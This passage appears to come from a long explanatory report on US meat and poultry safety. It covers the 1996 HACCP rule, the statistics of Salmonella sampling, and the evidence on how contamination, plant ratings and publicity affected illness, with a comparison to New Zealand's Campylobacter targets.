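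Not all inspectors welcomed the change. In *Reflecting on 25 Years of PR/HACCP*, Connolly interviewed John Linville, who was in charge of inspection at an Alabama poultry plant when HACCP arrived and later directed FSIS's policy development staff. Linville recalled that "letting the system work" was "a tough pill to swallow" for people in the field, though he now considers HACCP a great improvement. FSIS had also expected the rule to increase its laboratory scientists' workload by 261 per cent, and the laboratories began testing samples seven days a week.

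### How much can 51 chickens show?

FSIS based its Salmonella standards on national surveys, in which 20 per cent of broiler carcasses carried the bacteria. To check a plant, the agency collected 51 samples, usually one or more a day, and allowed at most 12 positives. It chose these numbers so that a plant with a true rate of 20 per cent would pass about 80 per cent of the time.

The calculation is the same as for tossing a weighted coin 51 times. If a share *p* of the plant's carcasses carries Salmonella, the chance of exactly *k* positives is C(51, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(51 − *k*), where C(51, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* carcasses from 51. The chance of passing is the sum of these chances for *k* from 0 to 12.

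| True share of carcasses with Salmonella | Average number of positives in 51 | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three sets in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 99.9% | Almost zero |
| 20% | 10.2 | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 12.8 | 47.9% | 14% |
| 30% | 15.3 | 19.8% | 52% |
| 40% | 20.4 | 1.0% | 97% |

The last column matters because the penalties built up over three sets. As FSIS (1997) explained, a plant that failed once had to take immediate action, and one that failed again had to reassess its HACCP plan. After a third failure, FSIS would suspend inspection of that product. If a plant changed nothing between sets, as the column assumes, it would almost never lose inspection through bad luck at the baseline rate, but at 30 per cent it would have nearly an even chance of keeping it.

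The limit of 12 positives in 51 samples, or 23.5 per cent, is above the 20 per cent standard so that plants meeting the standard rarely fail by chance. If FSIS had allowed only 10, a plant exactly at the standard would have failed 44 per cent of the time. But the higher limit also lets a plant at 25 per cent pass nearly half its tests. With only 51 samples, any limit that reliably passes plants at the standard will also often pass plants somewhat above it.

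A plant with a 10 per cent share of positive samples will almost always pass the test, and one at 40 per cent will almost always fail. The test is poor at separating plants near the standard. Twelve positives in 51 samples are consistent with a true share of about 13 to 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Distinguishing 20 per cent from 25 per cent, with no more than a 5 per cent chance of error either way, would take about 750 samples.

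A random sample of 51 birds is about as precise for a plant that slaughters millions as for a much smaller one, because precision depends on how many birds the laboratory tests, not on what fraction they make up. A bigger concern is that birds from one flock tend to be infected together. If several samples come from the same flock, the number of positives will vary more than the table shows. Taking the samples on different days reduces this problem.

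Each test also shows only whether Salmonella is present, so a carcass with a few of the bacteria counts the same as one with thousands, although the second is more likely to make someone ill. FSIS said it would consider standards based on the number of bacteria, but it did not set any in 1996.

Passing also did not mean that the chicken was safe. The agency acknowledged that it had no scientific basis for naming a safe level of Salmonella, so it required plants to do at least as well as the national average for their product. The permitted share of positive samples was therefore 1 per cent for steers and heifers, 20 per cent for broilers and 49.9 per cent for ground turkey. These differences reflected the industry's existing performance, not how dangerous Salmonella is in each kind of meat.

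A standard based on the industry's average also becomes easy to meet if the industry improves, and FSIS said from the start that it intended to lower the limits over time. Under the current limit of 5 positives in 51, a broiler plant at the old 20 per cent baseline would pass only about 4 per cent of the time.

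## Did contamination and illness fall after HACCP?

Raw meat in the United States carried less Salmonella after the 1996 rule than before it, but the overall rate of Salmonella infection has hardly changed. People also catch Salmonella from eggs, vegetables, water and live animals, so it is hard to say how much illness HACCP prevented.

### Salmonella on raw meat

FSIS surveyed Salmonella nationally before the rule took effect, and from 1998 it tested plants against the new standards. FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003* compares the two sets of results.

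| Product | Positive before the rule | Positive in 2000 | Positive in 2003 | Samples in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 20.0% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 6,468 |
| Pigs | 8.7% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 5,924 |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2,599 |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4,480 |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 29,097 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 296 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 1,004 |

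Ground beef test results improved every year from 1998 to 2003. Small pig plants improved even faster, with the share of positive tests falling from 18.0 per cent in 1999, their first year under the rule, to 3.5 per cent in 2001.

Contamination of chicken followed a different pattern. The rate for broilers had already fallen to 10.8 per cent in 1998, the first year of testing. It reached its lowest point in 2000, then rose for several years before falling again. Most of the fall therefore came before large plants started HACCP or in their first year of it. Plants may have improved early, since they had known the requirements since July 1996 and had needed written sanitation procedures since January 1997. But part of the fall may be due to differences in how FSIS collected and averaged the samples.

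FSIS warned that the earlier and later figures were averaged differently. In the earlier surveys it gave more weight to plants that produced more meat, so the results estimated the share of the national supply that carried Salmonella. In the later figures every sample counts equally, regardless of plant size. For broilers this probably makes the fall look slightly too small, because large plants had the lowest rate in 2003 (12.2 per cent) and would count for more in a weighted average. For ground beef it makes the fall look too big, because large plants had the highest rate (2.7 per cent) but supplied only 1,106 of the 29,097 samples. Even 2.7 per cent is far below the original 7.5 per cent, so weighting alone can't explain the improvement.

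FSIS also warned that it had designed the programme to check individual plants, not to measure national trends. It sampled different plants from year to year, so some of the change between years may reflect which plants it sampled. FSIS reported that the combined share of positive samples for all seven products fell each year from 2000 to 2003, even after it adjusted for the mix of products. But more than half the samples were ground beef, and in 2003 the share of positive samples rose for all three poultry products.

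According to a column in the poultry trade publication WATTAgNet, a review panel at the USDA's risk assessment office found major differences between the carcass sampling methods used in the surveys and those used under the rule. If the later method picked up fewer bacteria, contamination would appear to fall even if the meat stayed the same. This objection is weaker for ground beef, which isn't sampled by swabbing or rinsing carcasses.

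Averages also don't show how bad the worst plants were. If every broiler plant had matched the 2003 average of 12.8 per cent of samples testing positive for Salmonella, about 1 per cent of the 51-sample sets would have failed the Salmonella standard. In fact 17 of 127 sets (13 per cent) failed, which suggests that some plants were much worse than average.

In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (2020), FSIS analysts Williams, Ebel and colleagues later compared more than 650,000 samples collected between 2000 and 2018 with about 100,000 from shops. They found that contamination fell overall, though the size and even the direction of the change varied between products and periods. They also concluded that they could not identify the causes from these data.

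### What happened to infections

Most of the evidence on illness comes from FoodNet, a surveillance network that CDC runs with state health departments and the federal food agencies. Its staff contact every clinical laboratory in their areas and record the infections diagnosed there. FoodNet covered 14.2 million people when it began in 1996 and 41.5 million by 2003. Most people with food poisoning never have a laboratory test, so the network tracks changes in illness better than it measures the total. It also has only two years of data from before the first plants had to run HACCP plans.

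The first results were encouraging. In CIDRAP's *Foodborne bacterial disease rates dropped 23% from 1996 to 2001, CDC says*, the CDC's Robert Tauxe named the new system for slaughter and processing plants as a likely reason for the drop. He pointed out that four infections had declined while the USDA was introducing the system.

The evidence soon became less clear. The table below compares two reports that CDC published a year apart, *Preliminary FoodNet Data on the Incidence of Foodborne Illnesses* and *Preliminary FoodNet Data on the Incidence of Infection with Pathogens*. Both adjust for FoodNet's growth.

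| Infection | Change from 1996 to 2002 | Change from 1996 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yersinia | Down 43% | Down 49% |
| Campylobacter | Down 24% | Down 28% |
| Listeria | Down 38% | No significant change |
| Salmonella | No significant change | Down 17% |
| E. coli O157 | No significant change | Down 42% |

One more year of data reversed the result for three of the five infections. Cryptosporidium, a parasite that spreads mainly through water, was about as common in 2002 as in 1997 but 51 per cent less common in 2003, a drop that no rule for meat plants would explain. Judgements of HACCP that compare 1996 with a single later year therefore depend heavily on which year is chosen.

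Campylobacter is common on chicken, but the 1996 rule set no performance standard for it. Better hygiene in plants could explain its decline by having reduced several kinds of bacteria at once, but causes outside the plants could explain it just as well.

The fall in Salmonella did not last. Surveillance recorded 13.7 cases per 100,000 people in 1997 and 14.7 in 2004, when the national target for 2010 was 6.8. Farm Progress (2011) reported CDC's finding that Salmonella infections had not declined in 15 years. In a CDC report of July 2026, *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections*, Tierney, Louis and colleagues estimate 13.3 infections per 100,000 in 2004 and 15.6 in 2024, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, and describe the rate as stable over the period. The 2024 rate for infections caught inside the United States, excluding typhoid and related fevers, was 15.2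 per 100,000. The target for 2030 is 11.5.

### Two attempts to measure the effect of HACCP

In 2012, two FSIS researchers, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, estimated that about 190,000 fewer people a year were getting Salmonella from chicken by 2000. Supporters of HACCP cite this figure more than any other. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) gives the number as if it were a total for 1996 to 2000. But the industry's NCC Washington Report (2012) describes it as the difference between 1995 and 2000, and the USDA Economic Research Service also reads it as an annual reduction.

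Williams and Ebel estimated the number of illnesses avoided using a model built from public health surveillance and surveys of slaughter plants, in which the share of contaminated broiler carcasses fell by 56 per cent between 1995 and 2000. A further fall of 13 per cent between 2000 and 2007 had no statistically significant effect on illness.

The number is plausible. If illness fell in the same proportion as contamination, chicken must have caused about 340,000 infections a year beforehand, roughly a quarter of the estimated 1.4 million Salmonella infections nationwide at the time. Preventing 190,000 would have cut the national total by about 14 per cent, within the range of 7 to 26 per cent that CDC gave for the decline between 1996 and 2003. But the estimate depends on an assumed link between contaminated carcasses and human illness, and it came from employees of the agency that wrote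 the rule.

A Tufts University study looked for an effect of HACCP in hospital records and did not find one nationally. *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly* (Chui, Webb and colleagues, 2009) identified 27,790 hospital stays involving Salmonella in about 200 million Medicare records from 1991 to 2004. Medicare covers about 95 per cent of Americans aged 65 or over, so the data are close to complete for that group.

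They fitted a "broken stick" to the weekly rates, meaning two straight trend lines that join at the start of 1997. In simplified form the model is

log(rate) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (weeks, before 1997) + *β*₂ × (weeks, from 1997) + seasonal terms

where *β*₁ is the slope before 1997 and *β*₂ the slope afterwards. The seasonal terms are needed because Salmonella peaks every summer. If HACCP had speeded up an existing decline, *β*₂ would be more negative than *β*₁. Nationally both came out at −0.0009 a week, a decline of about 4.6 per cent a year. The *p*-value for a change in slope was 0.92, so the data gave no sign of one.

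The change in trend varied by region. In the Pacific states, the annual decline went from about 1 per cent before 1997 to about 11 per cent afterwards. In the division made up of Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, a decline of about 8 per cent a year stopped. The other seven divisions showed no statistically significant change in trend. Chui and colleagues suggest several reasons why the South might have higher rates, including its climate, its elderly population's poorer health and its many chicken farms, but none of these obviously explains why the trend changed when it did.

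The study is weaker evidence against HACCP than the *p*-value suggests. It put the break at January 1997, but HACCP plans became mandatory at the first plants in January 1998 and at the last in 2000. The national slope after 1997 was also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 7.5 per cent a year, so the study could have missed a moderate change. The model compares long-run slopes, with a single straight line for 1997 to 2004. If illness fell quickly in the late 1990s and then levelled off, as Williams and Ebel believe, that line would average the two periods. The study acknowledges that it had no comparison group and that hospital stays might have been higher without the rule.

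### Could newer tests hide a decline?

For most of FoodNet's history, laboratories diagnosed Salmonella by culture, growing the bacteria from a patient's sample. Since 2013 they have increasingly used tests that detect a germ's genetic material or other markers without growing it. A single test can look for many germs at once, so the doctor does not need to suspect Salmonella in particular, and infections that would once have gone undiagnosed are easier to find.

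Tierney and colleagues compared infection rates in 2006–2014 with those in 2015–2023. The rate of infections diagnosed by culture fell from 15.7 to 9.9 per 100,000, while the rate for the newer tests rose from 0.2 to 6.2. Cases found by the newer tests tended to be milder and were less often part of known outbreaks. The researchers therefore warn that, in the totals, mild cases that laboratories used to miss might offset a real reduction in serious illness.

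Most of the fall in culture diagnoses comes from a change of test, though. Many laboratories still culture the bacteria after a positive result from a newer test. When Tierney and colleagues included those cases, culture-confirmed infections fell only from 15.7 to 14.3 per 100,000, or 9 per cent. The true fall could be larger, because some of the confirmed cases are mild ones that only the newer tests would have caught, or smaller, because laboratories don't culture every positive sample.

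The newer tests cannot explain why Salmonella did not fall between 1996 and 2012, because hardly any laboratories were using them then. A benefit from HACCP should have been easiest to see in those years.

### Separating the types of Salmonella

Differences between types of Salmonella may be a better explanation. There are more than 2,500 types, called serotypes, and some are much more common in certain foods than in others. FoodNet usually records the serotype of an infection, but not the food that caused it.

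Chicken also accounts for a smaller share of Salmonella illness than people might expect. *An Approach to Describe Salmonella Serotypes of Concern for Outbreaks* (Marshall, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that attributes 17 per cent of foodborne Salmonella illness in 2020 to chicken and 42 per cent to all meat and poultry. On those figures, halving the illness from chicken would reduce the total by less than 9 per cent, and a modest increase in illness from vegetables or eggs could cancel out that reduction.

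FSIS made this argument when critics said its standards for chicken had done nothing for public health. It compared the serotypes it found on meat from 2000 to 2009 with those that FoodNet found in patients. Years with more Enteritidis on chickens tended to be years with more human Enteritidis infections (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match). For Heidelberg, another common chicken serotype, the correlation was 0.82. Newport is rare on chickens, and its correlation was close to zero. Javiana turned up only about 30 times in more than 500,000 meat samples, so meat rules could hardly have prevented the doubling of human Javiana infections during the decade.

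Each of these correlations is based on ten yearly figures, and two trends in the same direction will often correlate by chance. Eggs can also spread Enteritidis, and FSIS had no data on eggs. The agency called its case a "weight of evidence" and accepted that other explanations were possible. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* replied that a serotype might decline in one food and increase in another, which the comparison would not show.

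In *Trends in reported illness due to poultry- and nonpoultry associated Salmonella serotypes*, Powell (2024) applied the idea to a longer period, 1996 to 2019. He divided the ten serotypes that FoodNet reports most often into five associated with poultry (Enteritidis, Typhimurium, Infantis, Heidelberg and a variant of Typhimurium) and five that are not, including Newport and Javiana. Infections from the poultry group fell and infections from the other group rose, and both trends were statistically significant. Culture-confirmed Salmonella infections as a whole showed no significant trend because these two trends roughly cancelled out.

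The growing use of newer tests could have distorted this result, since laboratories can identify a serotype only if they culture the bacteria. *Trends in Reported Illness Due to Poultry- and Non-Poultry Associated Salmonella Serotypes* (Powell, 2023), a conference talk on the same work, addresses this problem with a second analysis, which uses each group's share of culture-confirmed cases instead of its rate. The chicken group's share still fell in this analysis, which also used a longer list of serotypes, chosen from samples of chicken parts.

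Powell said the decline was consistent with cleaner poultry but did not prove that cleaner poultry had caused it. The groups are also rough, because Typhimurium is common in pork and beef as well as poultry, so improvements in pork or beef could lower the poultry group's figures. Marshall and colleagues attribute the recent decline in outbreak illnesses from Heidelberg on chicken partly to vaccinating the birds, which happens long before slaughter.

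The effect of lower Salmonella contamination on illness also depends on which serotypes decline. The serotype Kentucky made up 29.5 per cent of the Salmonella that FSIS identified on chicken parts between 2015 and 2021, but it is not among the 45 serotypes most often found in patients. A plant could therefore improve its test results considerably by eliminating Kentucky, yet prevent almost no illness. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) criticised FSIS's standards for counting a reduction in any serotype as success.

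Outbreaks are a more direct check, because investigators can sometimes trace them to a food, and they show little improvement. Marshall and colleagues counted 44 Salmonella outbreaks from chicken in both 2012–2016 and 2017–2021, though the number of people who fell ill in them dropped from 1,608 to 1,327. But outbreaks cause only a small part of all Salmonella illness, and better laboratory methods may be finding outbreaks that investigators once missed.

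### E. coli O157:H7 and Listeria

The clearest link between a change in the plants and a change in illness is for E. coli O157:H7. By 2002, every meat plant had been running a HACCP plan for at least two years, but the infection rate was still about the same as in 1996. In October 2002, FSIS told makers of raw ground beef to reassess their plans specifically for this organism. Many beef plants also began or continued to hold each lot of ground beef until it tested negative. FoodNet's diagnosed cases fell from 647 in 2002 to 443 in 2003, even though the network covered more people, and FSIS found the organism less often in ground beef.

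A large outbreak at an Oregon county fair had pushed up the 2002 figure, but the decline lasted beyond a single year. Farm Progress reported in 2011 that these infections had fallen by almost half over 15 years, while Salmonella infections had not fallen at all.

The timing suggests that having a HACCP plan was not enough. Plants made progress when they revised their plans for one specific hazard and tested the product before selling it. Because they made both changes together, nobody can separate the effects. Testing every lot lets a plant hold back the lots that fail, unlike the occasional sampling that FSIS had thought of little use for so rare an organism.

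The evidence of success against Listeria is less convincing. Listeria can grow in a refrigerator, so it is a particular danger in cooked meats that people eat cold. The apparent fall of 38 per cent by 2002 was no longer statistically significant a year later. Infections had already fallen by almost half between 1989 and 1993, years before HACCP became compulsory, after outbreak investigations and a ban on any detectable Listeria in ready-to-eat food. According to CDC's *FoodNet 2023 Preliminary Data*, the infection rate in 2023 was no lower than in 2016–2018 and still above the national target.

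### How much of the change was due to HACCP?

The 1996 rule introduced both HACCP and Salmonella testing, and FSIS began testing each plant when that plant's HACCP plan came into force. Comparing contamination levels by date therefore cannot show whether plants became cleaner because they had to analyse their hazards or because the government had begun testing their chickens.

CDC lists other changes during the same years: new technology for removing bacteria from food, consumer education, tighter control of imported food, rules on refrigerating eggs, and HACCP for seafood and juice. Restaurant chains and other large buyers were also demanding safer meat from their suppliers. Economists at the USDA Economic Research Service credit both stricter regulation and market changes for the improvement in food safety. The effects of the two are hard to separate, since a plant might install a carcass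 wash to satisfy a hamburger chain and then write it into its HACCP plan.

The staggered start could have let researchers test the rule properly by comparing large plants under it with smaller ones still waiting for it, but FSIS took almost no samples from the smaller plants until the rule applied to them. Illness data don't allow this comparison either, because shoppers buy meat from plants of every size and FoodNet does not record which plant the meat came from.

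One study of HACCP did have a comparison of this kind, but it is about juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among products that a rule covers with the change among products that it doesn't. If illnesses from juice fall and illnesses from other foods don't, a general improvement in food safety is a less likely explanation. The result supports HACCP as a method, but it isn't evidence about meat, because it involves a different agency, a different product and a few hundred illnesses a year, compared with the 190,000 claimed for chicken.

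Some critics think the claim that meat became safer could never be disproved. A column in WATTAgNet complained that FSIS assumed there was an improvement and that increases elsewhere were hiding it. That objection was fair while the agency had only the total number of infections. Powell's analysis partly answers it by showing that infections from poultry serotypes fell, when they could have stayed level or risen.

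The 1996 rule as a whole probably made raw meat cleaner. Contamination of ground beef and broilers fell when the rule came in, and by more than the known sampling problems can easily explain. The rule probably also prevented some illness from chicken in the late 1990s, though the estimate of how much depends heavily on one model. The evidence that HACCP plans in particular caused these improvements is much weaker. Chicken became more contaminated again after 2000 while every plant still had its plan, and E. coli O157:H7 infections fell only after plants had revised their plans and many were testing each lot of ground beef. No American data show what the plans would have achieved without government tests of the meat.

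## What happened when product tests carried weak or strong consequences?

All federally inspected meat plants in the United States have had to run HACCP plans since January 2000, but the consequences of failing a Salmonella test have changed several times. A court weakened them in 2001. From 2006, FSIS strengthened them for chicken plants, first by rating the plants and then by publishing the names of those with poor results. Salmonella on chicken became more common in the early 2000s and much rarer after 2006. The plans were compulsory throughout, so having one cannot explain the difference.

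### How FSIS lost the power to close plants

Under the 1996 rule, the penalty for failing three sets of Salmonella tests in a row was suspension of inspection. FSIS tried to impose it on Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas ground beef company. The appeals court's opinion, Higginbotham's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), describes the case. Supreme started its HACCP plan in June 1998, and FSIS began testing its beef that November against a limit of 7.5 per cent positive. In the first set, 47 per cent of samples were positive, and in the second, 20.8 per cent. Supreme appealed, saying its own tests on parallel samples had found only 7.5 per cent positive, but FSIS rejected the appeal. The third set was also heading for failure when FSIS moved to suspend inspection in October 1999.

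Supreme sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave. A district judge let the plant keep operating and later ruled that the Salmonella standard was unlawful. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in December 2001, but Supreme had gone bankrupt by then.

The case depended on the legal definition of adulterated meat, which includes meat prepared under insanitary conditions "whereby it may have been rendered injurious to health". The USDA argued that a high rate of Salmonella showed that a plant lacked proper controls. Supreme replied that the beef trimmings it bought already carried more Salmonella than other cuts, and the USDA did not dispute this. The judges held that "rendered" means the harmful change must happen inside the plant. FSIS tested only the finished meat, so it could not tell how much of the contamination had arrived with the trimmings.

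The USDA also argued that grinding spreads Salmonella from infected meat to clean meat. The court answered that Salmonella did not make raw beef adulterated, because ordinary cooking kills it, so spreading it through grinding did not either.

The court rejected the Salmonella standard because, in its view, the standard regulated which raw materials a grinder bought. FSIS could still test for Salmonella. The judges saw no conflict with an earlier decision that the government could require fish smokers to heat and salt their fish against botulism, even if the bacteria were already in the fish when it arrived. The government could therefore tell a plant how to treat contaminated raw material, but couldn't close it over contamination in the finished product. The court had identified a real weakness of output inspection, since a bad result does not show who caused it. Testing the meat on arrival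 as well would have helped to show where the contamination came from.

FSIS kept testing. But a plant that failed three times in a row now faced closer oversight and could keep producing, according to Ollinger and Bovay's *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* (2020).

### Chicken got worse while other meat improved

The share of chicken carcasses testing positive rose from about 9 per cent in 2000 to 14 per cent in 2005. The timing only loosely fits the ruling as the cause. At the average plant, the rate had already reached about 12 per cent in 2001, after the district court ruled but before the appeals court did. Other kinds of meat improved under the same weak penalties. Ollinger and Bovay report that positives fell by 59 per cent in ground beef, the product at issue in the case, and by about half in pigs. Beef grinders had other reasons to clean up, including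 the ban on E. coli O157:H7.

Chicken plants had less reason to do so. Their customers could not see the test results, and many plants easily met the loose limit of 12 positives in 51. According to Ollinger and Rhodes (2017), in *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety*, FSIS had to consider the cost to manufacturers when it set the limit, and it took falling contamination as evidence that they could afford a lower one. Contamination did not fall between 2000 and 2003, so FSIS could not lower the limit. An industry that wanted to keep a lax standard therefore had a reason not to improve, though any single plant had little influence on the national average.

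FSIS turned to publicity instead. In 2003 it raised the possibility of publishing each plant's results, and in 2004 it said it would oversee plants that did badly more closely. In February 2006 it announced the three categories and warned that it would favour publishing results if fewer than 90 per cent of chicken plants reached Category 1.

| Period | Positives allowed in 51 samples | Consequence of a poor result |
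|---|---|---|
| 2000 to May 2006 | 12 | Closer oversight after repeated failures |
| May 2006 to March 2008 | 6 for Category 1, 12 for Category 2 | A private rating and a threat of publication |
| March 2008 to June 2011 | The same | FSIS names Category 2 and 3 plants on its website |
| July 2011 to May 2015 | 2 for Category 1, 5 for Category 2 | FSIS names Category 3 plants only |
| May 2015 to November 2018 | The same shares, over a rolling 52 weeks | FSIS names Category 3 plants only |

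By 2010 the share of positive carcasses had fallen to about 5 per cent. Ollinger and Bovay applied the 2006 categories to each plant's results for each year, including the years before the categories existed. The next table is calculated from their counts.

| Years | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 2004–2005 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 2006–2007 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
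| 2008–2010 | 89% | 10% | 2% |

The industry came within about a percentage point of the 90 per cent that FSIS demanded only after the agency started naming plants.

### Did publicity cause the improvement?

Ollinger and Bovay studied 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010, with 1,361 yearly observations (plant-years) in all. They compared each plant with itself over time. In simplified form, their model is

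share positive = plant effect + trend + *ρ*₁ × (from 2004) + *ρ*₂ × (from 2006) + *ρ*₃ × (from 2008) + other factors

where each *ρ* measures how far the share shifted after a change of policy. The other factors include the plant's results in the previous year, recent Salmonella recalls and the amount of news coverage.

The 2003 and 2004 announcements reduced the share of positive tests only at plants that had failed the year before, by about 5 percentage points relative to other plants. After the 2006 announcement, the share fell by 6 to 10 points across the industry. It fell by another 3 to 5 points after FSIS began publishing names in 2008, so by these estimates the threat of publicity reduced positive tests more than publicity itself did.

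The study had no control group. FSIS inspects all but the tiniest chicken plants, and each policy applied to all of them at once, so anything else that happened around 2006 could have contributed to the result. Pig and ground beef plants offer a partial comparison, because FSIS rated them too but did not threaten to name them. Ollinger and Bovay found no effect there, but they call the comparison only suggestive. Contamination in those industries was already following a different trend.

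The estimates may also be too large. The 2006 and 2008 effects add up to between 9 and 15 points, but contamination actually fell by about 9. The estimated total can exceed the actual fall because the model assumes that contamination would otherwise have kept rising by roughly a point a year. If the rise would have stopped anyway, the policies had a smaller effect than estimated.

After the 2003 and 2004 announcements, plants with poor records improved by about 5 points, which Ollinger and Bovay attribute to closer oversight, while plants with good records got worse by about 6. Both changes could be partly luck. The researchers sorted the plants by their test results from 2000 to 2003, so some will have ended up in the best or worst group by chance, and their later results would move back towards the average whatever FSIS did.

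In 2008, the plants with good and middling records improved by a further 4 to 6 points, while those with poor records did not. Luck is a less likely explanation for this change, which came several years after the plants were sorted. Ollinger and Bovay think the poor performers may have sold to less demanding customers and found it cheaper to accept extra inspections than to invest in cleaner chicken. About two thirds of chicken plants had contracts with buyers whose standards were stricter than the government's, and those plants could lose a customer if they appeared on the FSIS list.

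John Bovay returned to the question with better data, the results of individual carcass tests from 1999 to 2018. In a working paper, *Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure* (Bovay, 2020), he looked for sudden changes on the dates when policies took effect. When FSIS published the first list in March 2008, the share of positive tests fell by 5.1 percentage points from 9.2 per cent, a drop of about 55 per cent. He found no such drop in 2006. The two studies may still be compatible. If plants responded to the 2006 threat gradually, for example by installing new equipment, the improvement would show up in yearly averages but not as a sudden change on a particular date.

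### Customers who reject contaminated meat

The USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service buys ground beef for school lunches and, like any large customer, can set its own terms. It allows no Salmonella and rejects beef that fails its standards. USDA researchers, whose work Ollinger and Rhodes summarise, compared the beef that the same suppliers sold to schools and to other customers, so the comparison does not depend on dates. They found Salmonella in 0.7 per cent of samples of the school beef and 1.6 per cent of samples of the rest. At plants approved to supply schools but not doing so, the figure was 4.1 per cent.

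All these plants had HACCP plans, and the first two figures come from the same companies, so the school lunch evidence is stronger in one respect than a comparison between years. But the school contracts also require more frequent testing and the removal of tendons and other risky parts, and a supplier may send its cleanest beef to schools. The difference shows what all the terms of a strict contract can achieve together, including rejection.

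### Working to the threshold

A plant that only wants a good rating has no reason to try harder once the rating is certain. Bovay tested for this by calculating how much room each plant had left at each point in a set of 51 samples:

leeway = (positives allowed − positives so far) ÷ samples still to come

Suppose a plant is allowed six positives and has had four after 41 samples. It can have two more in its 10 remaining samples, so its leeway is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If leeway falls below zero, the plant has already missed the target. If it reaches one, the plant has already met the target, because it would stay within the limit even if every remaining sample were positive.

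Between 2006 and 2008, when ratings were private, plants did worse after missing a target. Their next samples were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be positive once they could no longer reach Category 1, and 7.9 points more likely once they had also missed Category 2. From 2008 to 2011, when FSIS named the plants in both lower categories, results did not worsen significantly after a missed target. After 2011, at about the time FSIS stopped naming Category 2 plants, results worsened again for plants that missed Category 1.

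Another possible explanation is that birds from the same flock tend to be infected together. A plant misses a target when it has one positive sample too many, and the next sample may then be positive too, however hard the staff are trying. But this should have happened in every period, and Bovay's main analysis found no worsening before 2006 or from 2008 to 2011. The pattern may have begun in 2006 partly because of a change in the information plants received. According to *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella* (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017), FSIS announced that year that it would give plants each test result as soon as it was available, which made it easier for them to compare their results with the target.

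The distribution of results supports the same conclusion. From 2006 to 2008, 21 per cent of sets had five or six positives, just within the limit for Category 1, but only 8.4 per cent had seven or eight. Plants can't control Salmonella precisely enough to aim for exactly six, so this looks more like extra effort near the limit than falsified results.

FSIS tried to remove the incentive in 2015 by replacing fixed sets with a rolling 52-week window, so a single result could affect a plant's rating for up to 15 months. But when a plant was sure of avoiding Category 3 in the window about to end, its next samples were still 2.2 percentage points more likely to be positive. Some of Bovay's estimates change with the statistical method, and his data cover test results but not managers' actions. The most robust findings are that results worsened after plants missed Category 1 in 2006–2008 and that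 they worsened by a smaller amount in the post-2015 case.

### Did the tighter limit of 2011 backfire?

In July 2011 FSIS cut the limit for broilers from 12 positive samples in 51 to five. Bovay reports that this more than doubled the average share of positives, raising it by 6.8 percentage points. The increase came from the plants with the worst records, where the share rose by 17.7 points, while at middling plants it fell by 3.9 points. He suggests that the worst plants gave up because they could no longer meet the limit.

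The average increase appears only when Bovay leaves out the plants that had closed by the time he obtained the data. He excluded them because the closure of bad plants could make the industry look cleaner even if no plant had improved. But when he includes every plant, the 2011 change has no statistically significant effect.

Other estimates do not show an increase. Ollinger and Rhodes report that one of the two sharpest falls between 2005 and 2014 came immediately after the 2011 change. Ollinger, Lim and Evans, in *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, divided 164 plants into five groups by their past results. Only the second-worst group improved significantly, by 3.6 points, and that result was borderline. The three best groups already had rates low enough for Category 1 under the new limit. The worst group showed no significant change in that analysis, perhaps because FSIS had no formal way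 to penalise a plant for missing the standard.

In the same study, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 13.3 points in 2008–2009 to 2.8 points in 2012–2014. Some of that narrowing would have happened anyway, because the researchers ranked the plants partly on their results from the earlier period.

A lasting increase also fits poorly with Bovay's own yearly figures, which show the share of positive tests falling from 16.2 per cent in 2005 to 2.4 per cent in 2015. His method measures the jump around a single date, so there may have been a temporary rise among the worst plants. The studies agree more about plants close to or somewhat above the new limit, which seem to have improved. A tighter limit probably helps most where a plant can meet it with some effort, and does little for plants already well below it or far above it.

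### New Zealand's Campylobacter targets

In the United States, Salmonella contamination of chicken carcasses fell, but the overall rate of human Salmonella infection stayed flat. New Zealand had more success with Campylobacter. It had one of the highest reported infection rates in the world when its food safety authority and poultry industry began a campaign in 2006 and 2007. In 2008 the authority made a performance target compulsory for poultry processors, with an escalating response for those that missed it. The target took account of how many bacteria each carcass carried, whereas the American test recorded only whether Salmonella was present.

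Illness fell quickly. Sears, Baker and colleagues (2011), in *Marked Campylobacteriosis Decline after Interventions Aimed at Poultry, New Zealand*, found that reported cases fell by 54 per cent, from an average of 353.8 per 100,000 people in 2002–2006 to 161.5 in 2008. Hospital admissions fell by a similar proportion. The researchers also compared the genetic types of Campylobacter found in patients with those found in poultry and other sources, and estimated that cases from poultry had fallen by 74 per cent.

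The genetic evidence makes it much more likely that cleaner poultry caused the fall in infections. It doesn't show how much the compulsory target contributed, because processors had already begun voluntary measures and infections had started to fall before the target took effect. New Zealand also had the advantage that poultry caused a large share of its Campylobacter cases, so cleaner chicken could noticeably reduce the national total.

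### American policy since 2024

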